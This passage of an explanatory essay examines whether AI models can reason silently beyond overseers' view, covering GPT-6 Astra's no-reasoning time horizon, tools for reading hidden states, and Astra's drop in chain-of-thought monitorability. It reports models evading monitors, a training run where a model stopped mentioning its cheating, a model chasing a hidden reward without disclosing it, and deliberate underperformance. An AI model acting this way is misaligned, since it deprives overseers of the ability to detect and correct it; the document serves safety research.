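In September 2026 the team gave 37 of these benchmarks to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Their report, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would mean that the model had already reached the level they had forecast for around 2030. The model's service recorded no hidden reasoning tokens during the tests. These are some of the scores, all without written reasoning:

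| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (find the rule behind a pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The horizon is hard to estimate because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Locating the 50% point on a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the suite had too few long tasks for Astra to fail. A curve fitted only to the real single-token results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit on the uncertainty.

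The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This reduced the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. They argue that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as KenKen, so it would surely fail at longer versions. The result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are. Adding one benchmark with 32-hour tasks gives a median estimate of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty with tasks that start at one hour gives 13 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results.

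The assumption also poorly matches the curve it produces. With a horizon of 18.7 minutes and the fitted value of k, about 0.55, the formula gives Astra a 26% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, although the researchers had assumed 0%. Nobody knows whether the true figure is closer to 0% or 50%. The lower end of their range is easier to defend, because even the fit without imaginary benchmarks put the horizon above about 13 minutes.

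A 50% horizon is also a weak guide to reliability. By the same formula, Astra's chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. Of the 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon of their own, eight had one under three minutes, while one test of spotting sabotage had a horizon of 2.6 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately estimated 30 minutes using only maths problems. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the institute's warning that this figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the questions in training. The institute also had little time for its tests. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore only modest support for either.

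Contamination of the maths questions wouldn't by itself explain Astra's gains on visual patterns and chess, though those benchmarks are public too. Astra's prompt also differed from the earlier models' by telling it to answer from "immediate recall", which may have brought out more of its ability. The direct comparison of scores is still better evidence of a large jump than the horizons. Astra's horizon range of 8 minutes to an hour lies entirely inside GPT-5.5's, but on the same questions Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

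### When the two measures disagree

A model's horizon can grow while its depth stays the same. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take it several written steps, without adding layers. Better knowledge has the same effect, because a model that has memorised a useful result doesn't have to derive it. Filler text can also extend the horizon, without any training. When the Think Fast team added a count from 1 to 500 after each competition maths question, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. In a model like the smallest Gemma, doubling the length of the text with filler would add only eight steps to a depth of more than 4,000, so the gain must come almost entirely from extra work in parallel.

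Horizons were also growing faster than depth before Astra. They were doubling about once a year, while depth in openly published models was on course to double every three to four years. Astra's depth is secret, but according to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that it is less than twice GPT-4's. They add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Even that would be a smaller increase than the one in the estimated horizon, which grew at least fivefold if it rose from 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 to between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra.

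Models with the same NLS depth may also differ in ability. A model with 120 separate layers and one that runs 60 layers twice have about the same NLS depth, but the looped model can reuse a fact stored in an early layer on its second pass, while the model with separate layers has room to store more facts.

The two measures make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer can calculate depth in advance, and a model can't change the result by performing badly on purpose. A horizon measures what a model can do, but only if the test brings out its full ability. A model may fall short of that when told to answer at once, and it might also underperform on purpose. Training it on similar questions first could solve this problem but might also teach it new skills.

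Neither number measures how closely silent computation resembles extended thought. When you spend half an hour on a maths problem, you reach a series of intermediate results and use each one to get the next. Depth limits how long such a series could be, but DeepSeek's rescaling procedure is also a long series of dependent steps. A horizon of 30 minutes means a model often gets answers that would take a person 30 minutes, not that it does anything like 30 minutes of thinking. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which would take you several minutes on paper, without doing several minutes of thinking.

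Astra's result on chains of look-ups comes closer to showing a real sequence of steps. Each look-up depends on the one before, and Astra was right every time on chains of up to ten. It could still be using a shortcut, as Liang and Pan's model did with its arithmetic. To check, researchers would have to find the intermediate results inside the model and change them, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Claude.

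The horizon matters most for oversight if models can't hide reasoning in their text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking writing. OpenAI infers that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But if the horizon estimates are right, these could include tasks that would take a person 15 minutes or more. One reader of the Astra estimate argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for serious long-term planning if companies monitor their models competently.

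An agent that works for days could reason silently at every token. In a standard transformer, these short stretches of reasoning can't join into one long chain without passing through text. Memory that people can't read would let them join without text, and even a model that can reason only briefly in each forward pass could then carry a hidden plan from one day to the next.

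## Can hidden reasoning be read directly?

Written reasoning helps an overseer only because people can read it. If people could also read hidden states, a model could loop or feed vectors back into itself for thousands of steps and overseers could still follow all of its reasoning. Whoever runs the model can already record every number in those states, so the problem is translating them into something people understand.

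### A list of words for each vector

The simplest translation tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A model normally uses a matrix W to turn its last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state h from an earlier point:

word probabilities = softmax(W × normalise(h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the output is a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens adds one more matrix, which estimates how an earlier state will affect the final layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe a refined version that more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses.

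The logit lens suits Coconut and CODI because the vectors they produce already come from the last layer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) apply it to a GPT-2 trained with Coconut as the model solves a school math problem. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she has solved 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The list of tokens for the first vector includes 3 and 10, and the next list has 30 at the top. Two vectors later the list includes 5 and 8, and the one after that has 40 at the top. The last state before the answer has 70 at the top, the correct total in minutes.

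Even in this good case, the translation has gaps. The lists rarely contain signs for multiplying or adding, so a reader has to guess that 3 and 10 gave 30 by multiplication. One vector's list includes "whereas", which has no obvious connection to the problem. The lens always returns a list of words, whether or not the vector holds anything words could express.

### Do the vectors contain the working?

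Looking for reasoning in a vector makes sense only if the model needs the vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by ending the hidden phase early, with a marker inserted after zero to five of the usual six vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no vectors at all. Models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of those steps to reach the same answer.

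Coconut and CODI learn from worked solutions, while the models that answer at once usually don't, and this difference may have made the vectors seem useful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did equally well with and without its vectors, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had found the same for fine-tuned Coconut models on one of these puzzle sets.

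The models did need at least some of their vectors for school maths, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the vectors on these problems for the steps of known correct solutions. Their program works backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers used in each step appear among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the standard solution for 54% of correct answers. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% with numbers from the question but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors mostly held results rather than the numbers that produced them.

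When a model's answer was wrong, the program found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the contrast with right answers as evidence that the models reach right answers by the expected steps. But the method produces part of this contrast, because the search can begin only if the right answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always the case when the model answers correctly, but it was the case for only 47% to 56% of wrong answers. A comparison with random solutions to other problems is more reassuring. The program found even the best of five such solutions in only 2% to 8% of cases, although they involve numbers that the question seldom contains.

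An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to look for, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second program doesn't need one. It treats the top whole number in each vector's list as the result of a step and tries every way of getting that number from earlier results, nearby tokens and numbers in the question. It then tests each guess on altered questions. If a vector holds 3 × 10 = 30, changing Carmen's three crosswords to two should change the 30 to 20.

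The program tries three such changes per step. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found a complete chain of steps behind 93% of right answers when only one of the three changes had to work, and behind 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so the chain tends to be missing when an overseer would most like to know what went wrong. Coconut was also harder to read in the larger Llama model, where the share of verified chains fell by up to 49 percentage points.

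Changing the question shows that a vector keeps track of a certain result, but not that the model uses it.

### Training a detector for one property

Overseers may not need a full account of the reasoning if they can find out one thing about it, such as whether the model is cheating. A probe is a small classifier trained to answer one question of this kind from a hidden state. In its simplest form, it gives each number in the state a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

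probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the known answers for a set of examples. Running a probe takes little compute, but someone must first decide what to look for and collect those examples. A probe can also learn to recognise something that merely accompanied the property in the examples, and it will then fail when only one of the two is present.

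*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used probes to compare written and hidden reasoning directly. The study tested four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model: one that answered immediately, one that wrote out its steps, one trained with CODI, and one trained with SIM-CoT, a related method that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced. The probes were used to detect whether the model relied on a hint, such as a user saying they think the answer is 1020.

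Ferreira and colleagues counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. All the hints were correct, because repeating a wrong hint would reveal that the model had relied on it, whereas the model could have reached a correct answer without the hint. The released versions of CODI and SIM-CoT did worse on maths when given a hint, so the researchers first trained all four models to exploit hints.

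They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of reliance than to a randomly chosen case without reliance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

In maths, monitors that read the written steps did well because, when the model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with the last line of its working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor trained on the words that the logit lens produced from CODI's and SIM-CoT's vectors did about as well as one trained on real written steps. The text from SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder gave no such improvement.

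On everyday multiple-choice questions, written steps hardly helped the monitor. Many lines of reasoning can support the same everyday conclusion, so the model could write a plausible case for the hinted option. To confirm that the monitor needed contradictions, Ferreira and colleagues took the cases where the model had relied on the hint and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from an unrelated question. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. SIM-CoT's decoder failed completely on these questions, turning every vector into a phrase beginning with "People".

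A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the best monitor for most models and tasks. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the overseer's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or hidden. Their results support this conclusion better for familiar kinds of question than for new ones. The table gives the probe's score on question sets it had not trained on, with the change from its score on familiar questions in brackets.

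| Model | New maths questions | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written steps | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On new everyday questions, the two models that reason in vectors lost far more than the others, and the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing.

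The probe also worked very well on the model that answers at once, which has no intermediate reasoning to read, so what it detects must be available when the model answers, even without earlier steps. The probe is useful for catching reliance on a hint, but this result is little evidence that a probe could find a plan spread over many vectors. The study also tested only one small model and a habit that the researchers had trained into it.

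### A model whose drafts are partly text

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, is a larger and more realistic test. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in rounds. After each round, it passes on a draft in tokens and, for each position, an average of the candidate words' vectors weighted by their probabilities.

Brown-Cohen's and Sheffield's groups disagree about whether such blends count as readable, and the answer makes a huge difference for DiffusionGemma. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 steps if people can't read what passes between rounds, and up to 23,571 if they can. The matching ordinary model, Gemma 4, has a depth of up to 21,235, so DiffusionGemma is either 28.6 or 1.1 times as deep. The 608,016 figure assumes 48 rounds, but the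 model usually needs 12 to 16.

To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues used the logit lens to limit what the vectors could carry. In one version, each vector kept only the words with a probability above 3%, and in another, only the eight most likely words. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, so it didn't depend on anything in the vectors beyond a few words per position.

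Engels and colleagues then checked what those words were, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the words in even the earliest rounds either matched the word that finally appeared at or near that position or had a similar vector. The drafts were mostly early guesses at the text, which supports the smaller depth. The evidence was weaker with the eight most likely words. By the later rounds, the model often gave the top word nearly all the probability and the other seven looked like noise, but the researchers could not rule out that those seven carried some reasoning.

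DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on most of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in blocks, finishing each before starting the next, so the reasoning it carries from one block to the next is ordinary text.

Readable drafts don't necessarily make the reasoning easy to follow. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to be given before the reasoning. By the fourth round, the draft's answer was 9. Over the next three rounds, the model filled in the square roots further down and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone reading only the finished text would think the model had reached 8 before working out the square roots.

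In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to compute the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step, but it doesn't appear in the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary model, can't do this task without written reasoning. A monitor for a model that revises drafts might have to read them as well as the output, which is possible here because the drafts are mostly words.

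### Why these may be the easy cases

The vectors in Coconut, CODI and DiffusionGemma are all closely tied to words. Coconut's vectors replace written steps one by one, and CODI learns to match a model that has just read the written steps. DiffusionGemma's vectors are blends of word vectors by design. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that they may have succeeded in reading the vectors because the models were trained on written solutions. Engels and colleagues expect that other designs, or heavy training on final answers alone, could produce vectors that are much harder to read.

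Huginn, a looped model, gives some idea of how readable hidden reasoning is when a model learns from ordinary text rather than worked solutions. In BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, the logit lens produced nothing readable from Huginn's loops. It worked better when the student first passed each state through the model's closing block. On 732 + 359, the leading guess for the answer's third token then changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23, giving the correct answer, 1091.

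But passing a state through the closing block shows only what Huginn would answer if it stopped at that loop, not how it reached that answer. A 2025 study of the same model by Lu and colleagues, cited in an early version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper, found evidence against both step-by-step reasoning and gradual refinement of an answer. It also found that the words from the lens became less meaningful as the number of loops grew.

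The tasks have also been easy to check. A step in school maths is one of four operations on numbers that are mostly in the question, so a program can try all the possibilities. Even so, Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to limit their second test to 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted into a single token. Nobody has a similar list of the steps a model might take to mislead a supervisor. SIM-CoT's decoder failed on everyday questions, which shows how easily a method can fail when the steps are less uniform.

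Finally, none of these models had been trained in a way that rewarded evading a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their hidden states learned to evade it, and they ask whether reinforcement learning on vectors would have the same effect. If developers used a probe's output as a training signal, the model might learn to evade the probe while behaving as badly as before.

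### Translating vectors into sentences

A method for large models can't rely on a known list of steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt at such a method, which translates a hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English without needing examples of correct translations.

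The difficulty is that nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so nobody can mark the translation right or wrong. As Anthropic explains in a summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, the solution is to have a second model work backwards from the translation to the state. The method uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description.
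2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring this vector close to the original state, and it trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

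A score of 0 means the description was no better than having none, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a hidden state in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, which further training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

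This procedure doesn't guarantee that the description is true, or even that it means what it appears to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that carries the information in, for example, the number of commas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

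False statements are a bigger problem. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors were common and became no rarer with training, partly because the reward depends on how well the reconstructor can use the description. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Deleting false but related claims made the reconstructions worse, though by less than deleting true ones.

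Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims were more often right when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. But they could establish error rates only for claims about the model's input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Overseers care most about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and there is no text to check those against.

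The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries that people could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had become fixed on the idea that Russian was the user's first language. This prompted the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

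In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. A separate method for tracing which internal features influenced the output supported this account.

### Testing a translation by changing the model

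Interventions on the model provide a more direct check. If a description is right about what a hidden state contains, then changing the state to fit an altered description should change the model's behaviour to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and take the difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ. They then push the original state h in that direction, with α setting the strength:

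new h = h + α × (length of h) × Δ / (length of Δ)

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its internal state already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then pushed the model's internal state to match. When the push was strong enough, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The push worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

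A vector built from text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned, which would also explain this result. A second test avoids the problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, then used the edit to push the model's internal state at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the description had probably captured something about the model's reasons.

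A failed push is harder to interpret than a successful one. The description may be wrong, the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or the reconstructor may have built a poor vector. A successful push supports only the claim that the researchers edited, and other statements in the same description may still be false. Each test also requires running the model again, often many times. An investigator can do that after an incident, but a monitor that must decide within seconds whether to stop an agent may have to act on an untested translation.

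When intervention can't settle a claim, researchers can check whether the descriptions vary as expected. Models sometimes seem to recognise a safety test without saying so. In one such test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

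The method for counting these cases also shows how hard it would be to base an alarm on such a tool. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if even one description mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40% of conversations without any such suspicion would be counted as suspicious (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Requiring several matching descriptions would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a suspicion that appeared at only one token.

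### Where the tools stood in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a complete account of the mechanisms inside a neural network. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the team, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a worry that overseers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking silently. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

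Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating hidden states into text is proving feasible. Anthropic now uses translation tools as the basis for monitors it runs on models in use, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They therefore supplement written reasoning but can't yet replace it, even at the company with perhaps the most experience of reading hidden states. These tools also work on models that still write most of their long reasoning in words. A model that reasoned mainly in vectors would need better tools, and its overseers would have less text to check them against.

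## Has a deployed model moved in this direction, and what limits are proposed?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People still disagree about whether the repeated layers caused this, and the answer affects which limits would help.

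### The report and the reply

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, the kind of looping that Huginn uses. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. According to The Information, the technique wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking it much further.

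Ryan Greenblatt had just helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, mostly by reading chains of thought. Hashim quotes him as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt assumed that the looping in Astra was limited, but he mainly feared that developers would extend it until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was also alarmed. The forecasting group's AI 2027 scenario has a fictional company give its models this ability in March 2027. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

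OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". His reply reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, called it great news that the increase in depth seemed minor. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to get an industry-wide standard set up.

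### What outsiders know about the architecture

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, so it is fairly safe to assume that Astra loops to some extent. Outsiders don't know which layers repeat, how many times they run, or whether they run more times on harder questions. They also can't turn "within a factor of two" into a number, because GPT-4's depth is secret.

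Many people overstated the evidence when they responded to the report by saying that OpenAI had built a model that thinks in "neuralese", an informal name for extended reasoning in vectors that people can't read. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra could run at most about 240 in sequence between one token and the next, for example by running 60 layers four times. A 120-layer model that fed back a thousand continuous thoughts would run 120,000. Astra still has to write out most of a long argument in words.

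This reassurance may not hold if later loops overwrite the results of earlier ones in the cache, because the longest hidden chain can then keep growing as the text gets longer. Pachocki's figure rules this out only if he counted such chains, and he didn't explain how he counted.

Redwood Research points out that doubling the depth would also equal years of growth in ordinary models.

### The fall in monitorability

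OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought caught less of Astra's misbehaviour than they had with earlier models, partly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which give a monitor less information. The decline was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. On some other tests, the monitors still did almost perfectly. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol.

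OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. Developers want controllability to be low, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning when told to probably can't disguise it unprompted. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that its reasoning models had little of this control and that further training reduced it.

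In tests of evasion, Astra sometimes avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model released in November, was better at avoiding detection in some tests, according to its system card.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI's monitors in practice read the chain of thought as well as the actions. If the same kind of monitor raised these flags, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less in its chain of thought that a monitor would flag. The tests of Astra's actions don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that it behaves better.

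OpenAI warns in the system card that a similar fall in future generations would leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It also promises not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but it doesn't state the limit. Other evidence suggests that the trend is real. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the institute's own pre-release tests showed several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable getting weaker.

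### Did the loops cause it?

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. He said OpenAI had hidden the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users to reduce the pressure to make that reasoning presentable. He also gave three reasons why monitoring was weakening, none of which was the architecture.

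Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, so the pressure to look good is more likely to affect the reasoning, which OpenAI tries not to supervise. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Finally, better pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, lets them do more without written reasoning.

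In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used controllability and how much a model can do without writing as stand-ins for monitorability. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without writing, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

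Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, −log₂ p is 3 and the perplexity is 2³ = 8, as if the model had been choosing between eight equally likely tokens each time. It makes sense that a model with lower perplexity can do more without writing out its steps, because much of the text on the internet gives results without the working. To predict "17 × 24 = 408" well, a model has to do the multiplication before it writes the answer.

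The study gives architecture a role that Pachocki's essay left out, though he co-wrote the study. The two are compatible because an architectural change could increase silent reasoning in general but explain little of the fall in Astra.

Critics think the fall is too large for OpenAI's explanation. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, agrees that lower perplexity reliably makes models better at working without written reasoning, but argues that architecture can add to this. The figures here come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. GPT-6.2 Astra lay close to OpenAI's trend line for its models, but OpenAI had included Astra when fitting the line, and an unusual point pulls a line towards itself. When draganover fitted the line without Astra, the model was about 6.6 standard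 deviations above the trend on one benchmark and about 8 above it on another.

If the summary is accurate, something other than perplexity improved Astra's silent reasoning. The exact figures deserve less weight, because when a line is fitted to a few models that happen to lie close to it, the next model can easily seem many standard deviations away. The gap also doesn't identify the cause, which could be the loops, a change in the training data, or more reinforcement learning.

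Tomek Korbak, who was studying controllability at OpenAI in September, reported that it rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. He also found that it had closely tracked silent ability over several generations, which fits OpenAI's view that both come from greater capability. But that alone doesn't easily explain why the same kind of training now has the opposite effect.

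Training can make a model's reasoning less candid without any change of architecture. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning and could reward it. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions, while words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. OpenAI says that it put no direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, but the supervised messages that Pachocki describes could have a similar, weaker effect.

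Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's fall is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. That seems right. The loops are very unlikely to be the only cause, since better prediction and some kinds of training have similar effects in models without loops, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the loops contributed. The clearest test, which only OpenAI could run, would be to train two versions of Astra that differ only in their loops and compare how well monitors can follow them.

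### The case for a little recurrence

Running layers in a loop lets a company get more out of a smaller, cheaper model, which matters because many customers are complaining about the price of the best ones. There is also no obvious safety reason to allow 120 separate layers but forbid 60 layers that run twice, since both designs must write text to do a longer computation. On this view, developers should worry about how much a model can do between words, not whether it repeats layers.

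The main objection to allowing a little recurrence is that it is hard to keep the amount small. Once a company can train looped models, adding more loops is a much smaller step than adopting them was. If more loops work better, each company will also expect its competitors to add them. Several experts in Kahn's article were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Some people would therefore prefer a complete ban, because violations are easy to see. Allowing a little recurrence can also work, but only if others can check how much a company is using.

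### Proposals for disclosure and limits

Redwood Research wants companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. This would take almost no effort, since existing AI models can calculate a good bound from a description of the architecture. The main drawback for a company is that the figure reveals something about a secret design, though less if the company gives it as a multiple of a published model's depth. If a model can vary how many loops it runs, the most important figure is the maximum it uses in practice. Redwood also suggests that companies disclose when they train a model on the output of a deeper one, since the shallower model might inherit some of the deeper model's dangers. Publishing Astra's figure on 1 September would have settled much of what people argued about over the next few days.

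Korbak and Jasmine Wang, both then at OpenAI, called for the leading companies to commit jointly to avoiding models that reason in vectors. The companies could use the same depth measure to set a limit. No openly published model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. A limit of about 34,000 would therefore probably allow every current model while ruling out long reasoning in vectors. Companies would have to give up any gains from greater depth, and would need a way to know that their competitors had done the same.

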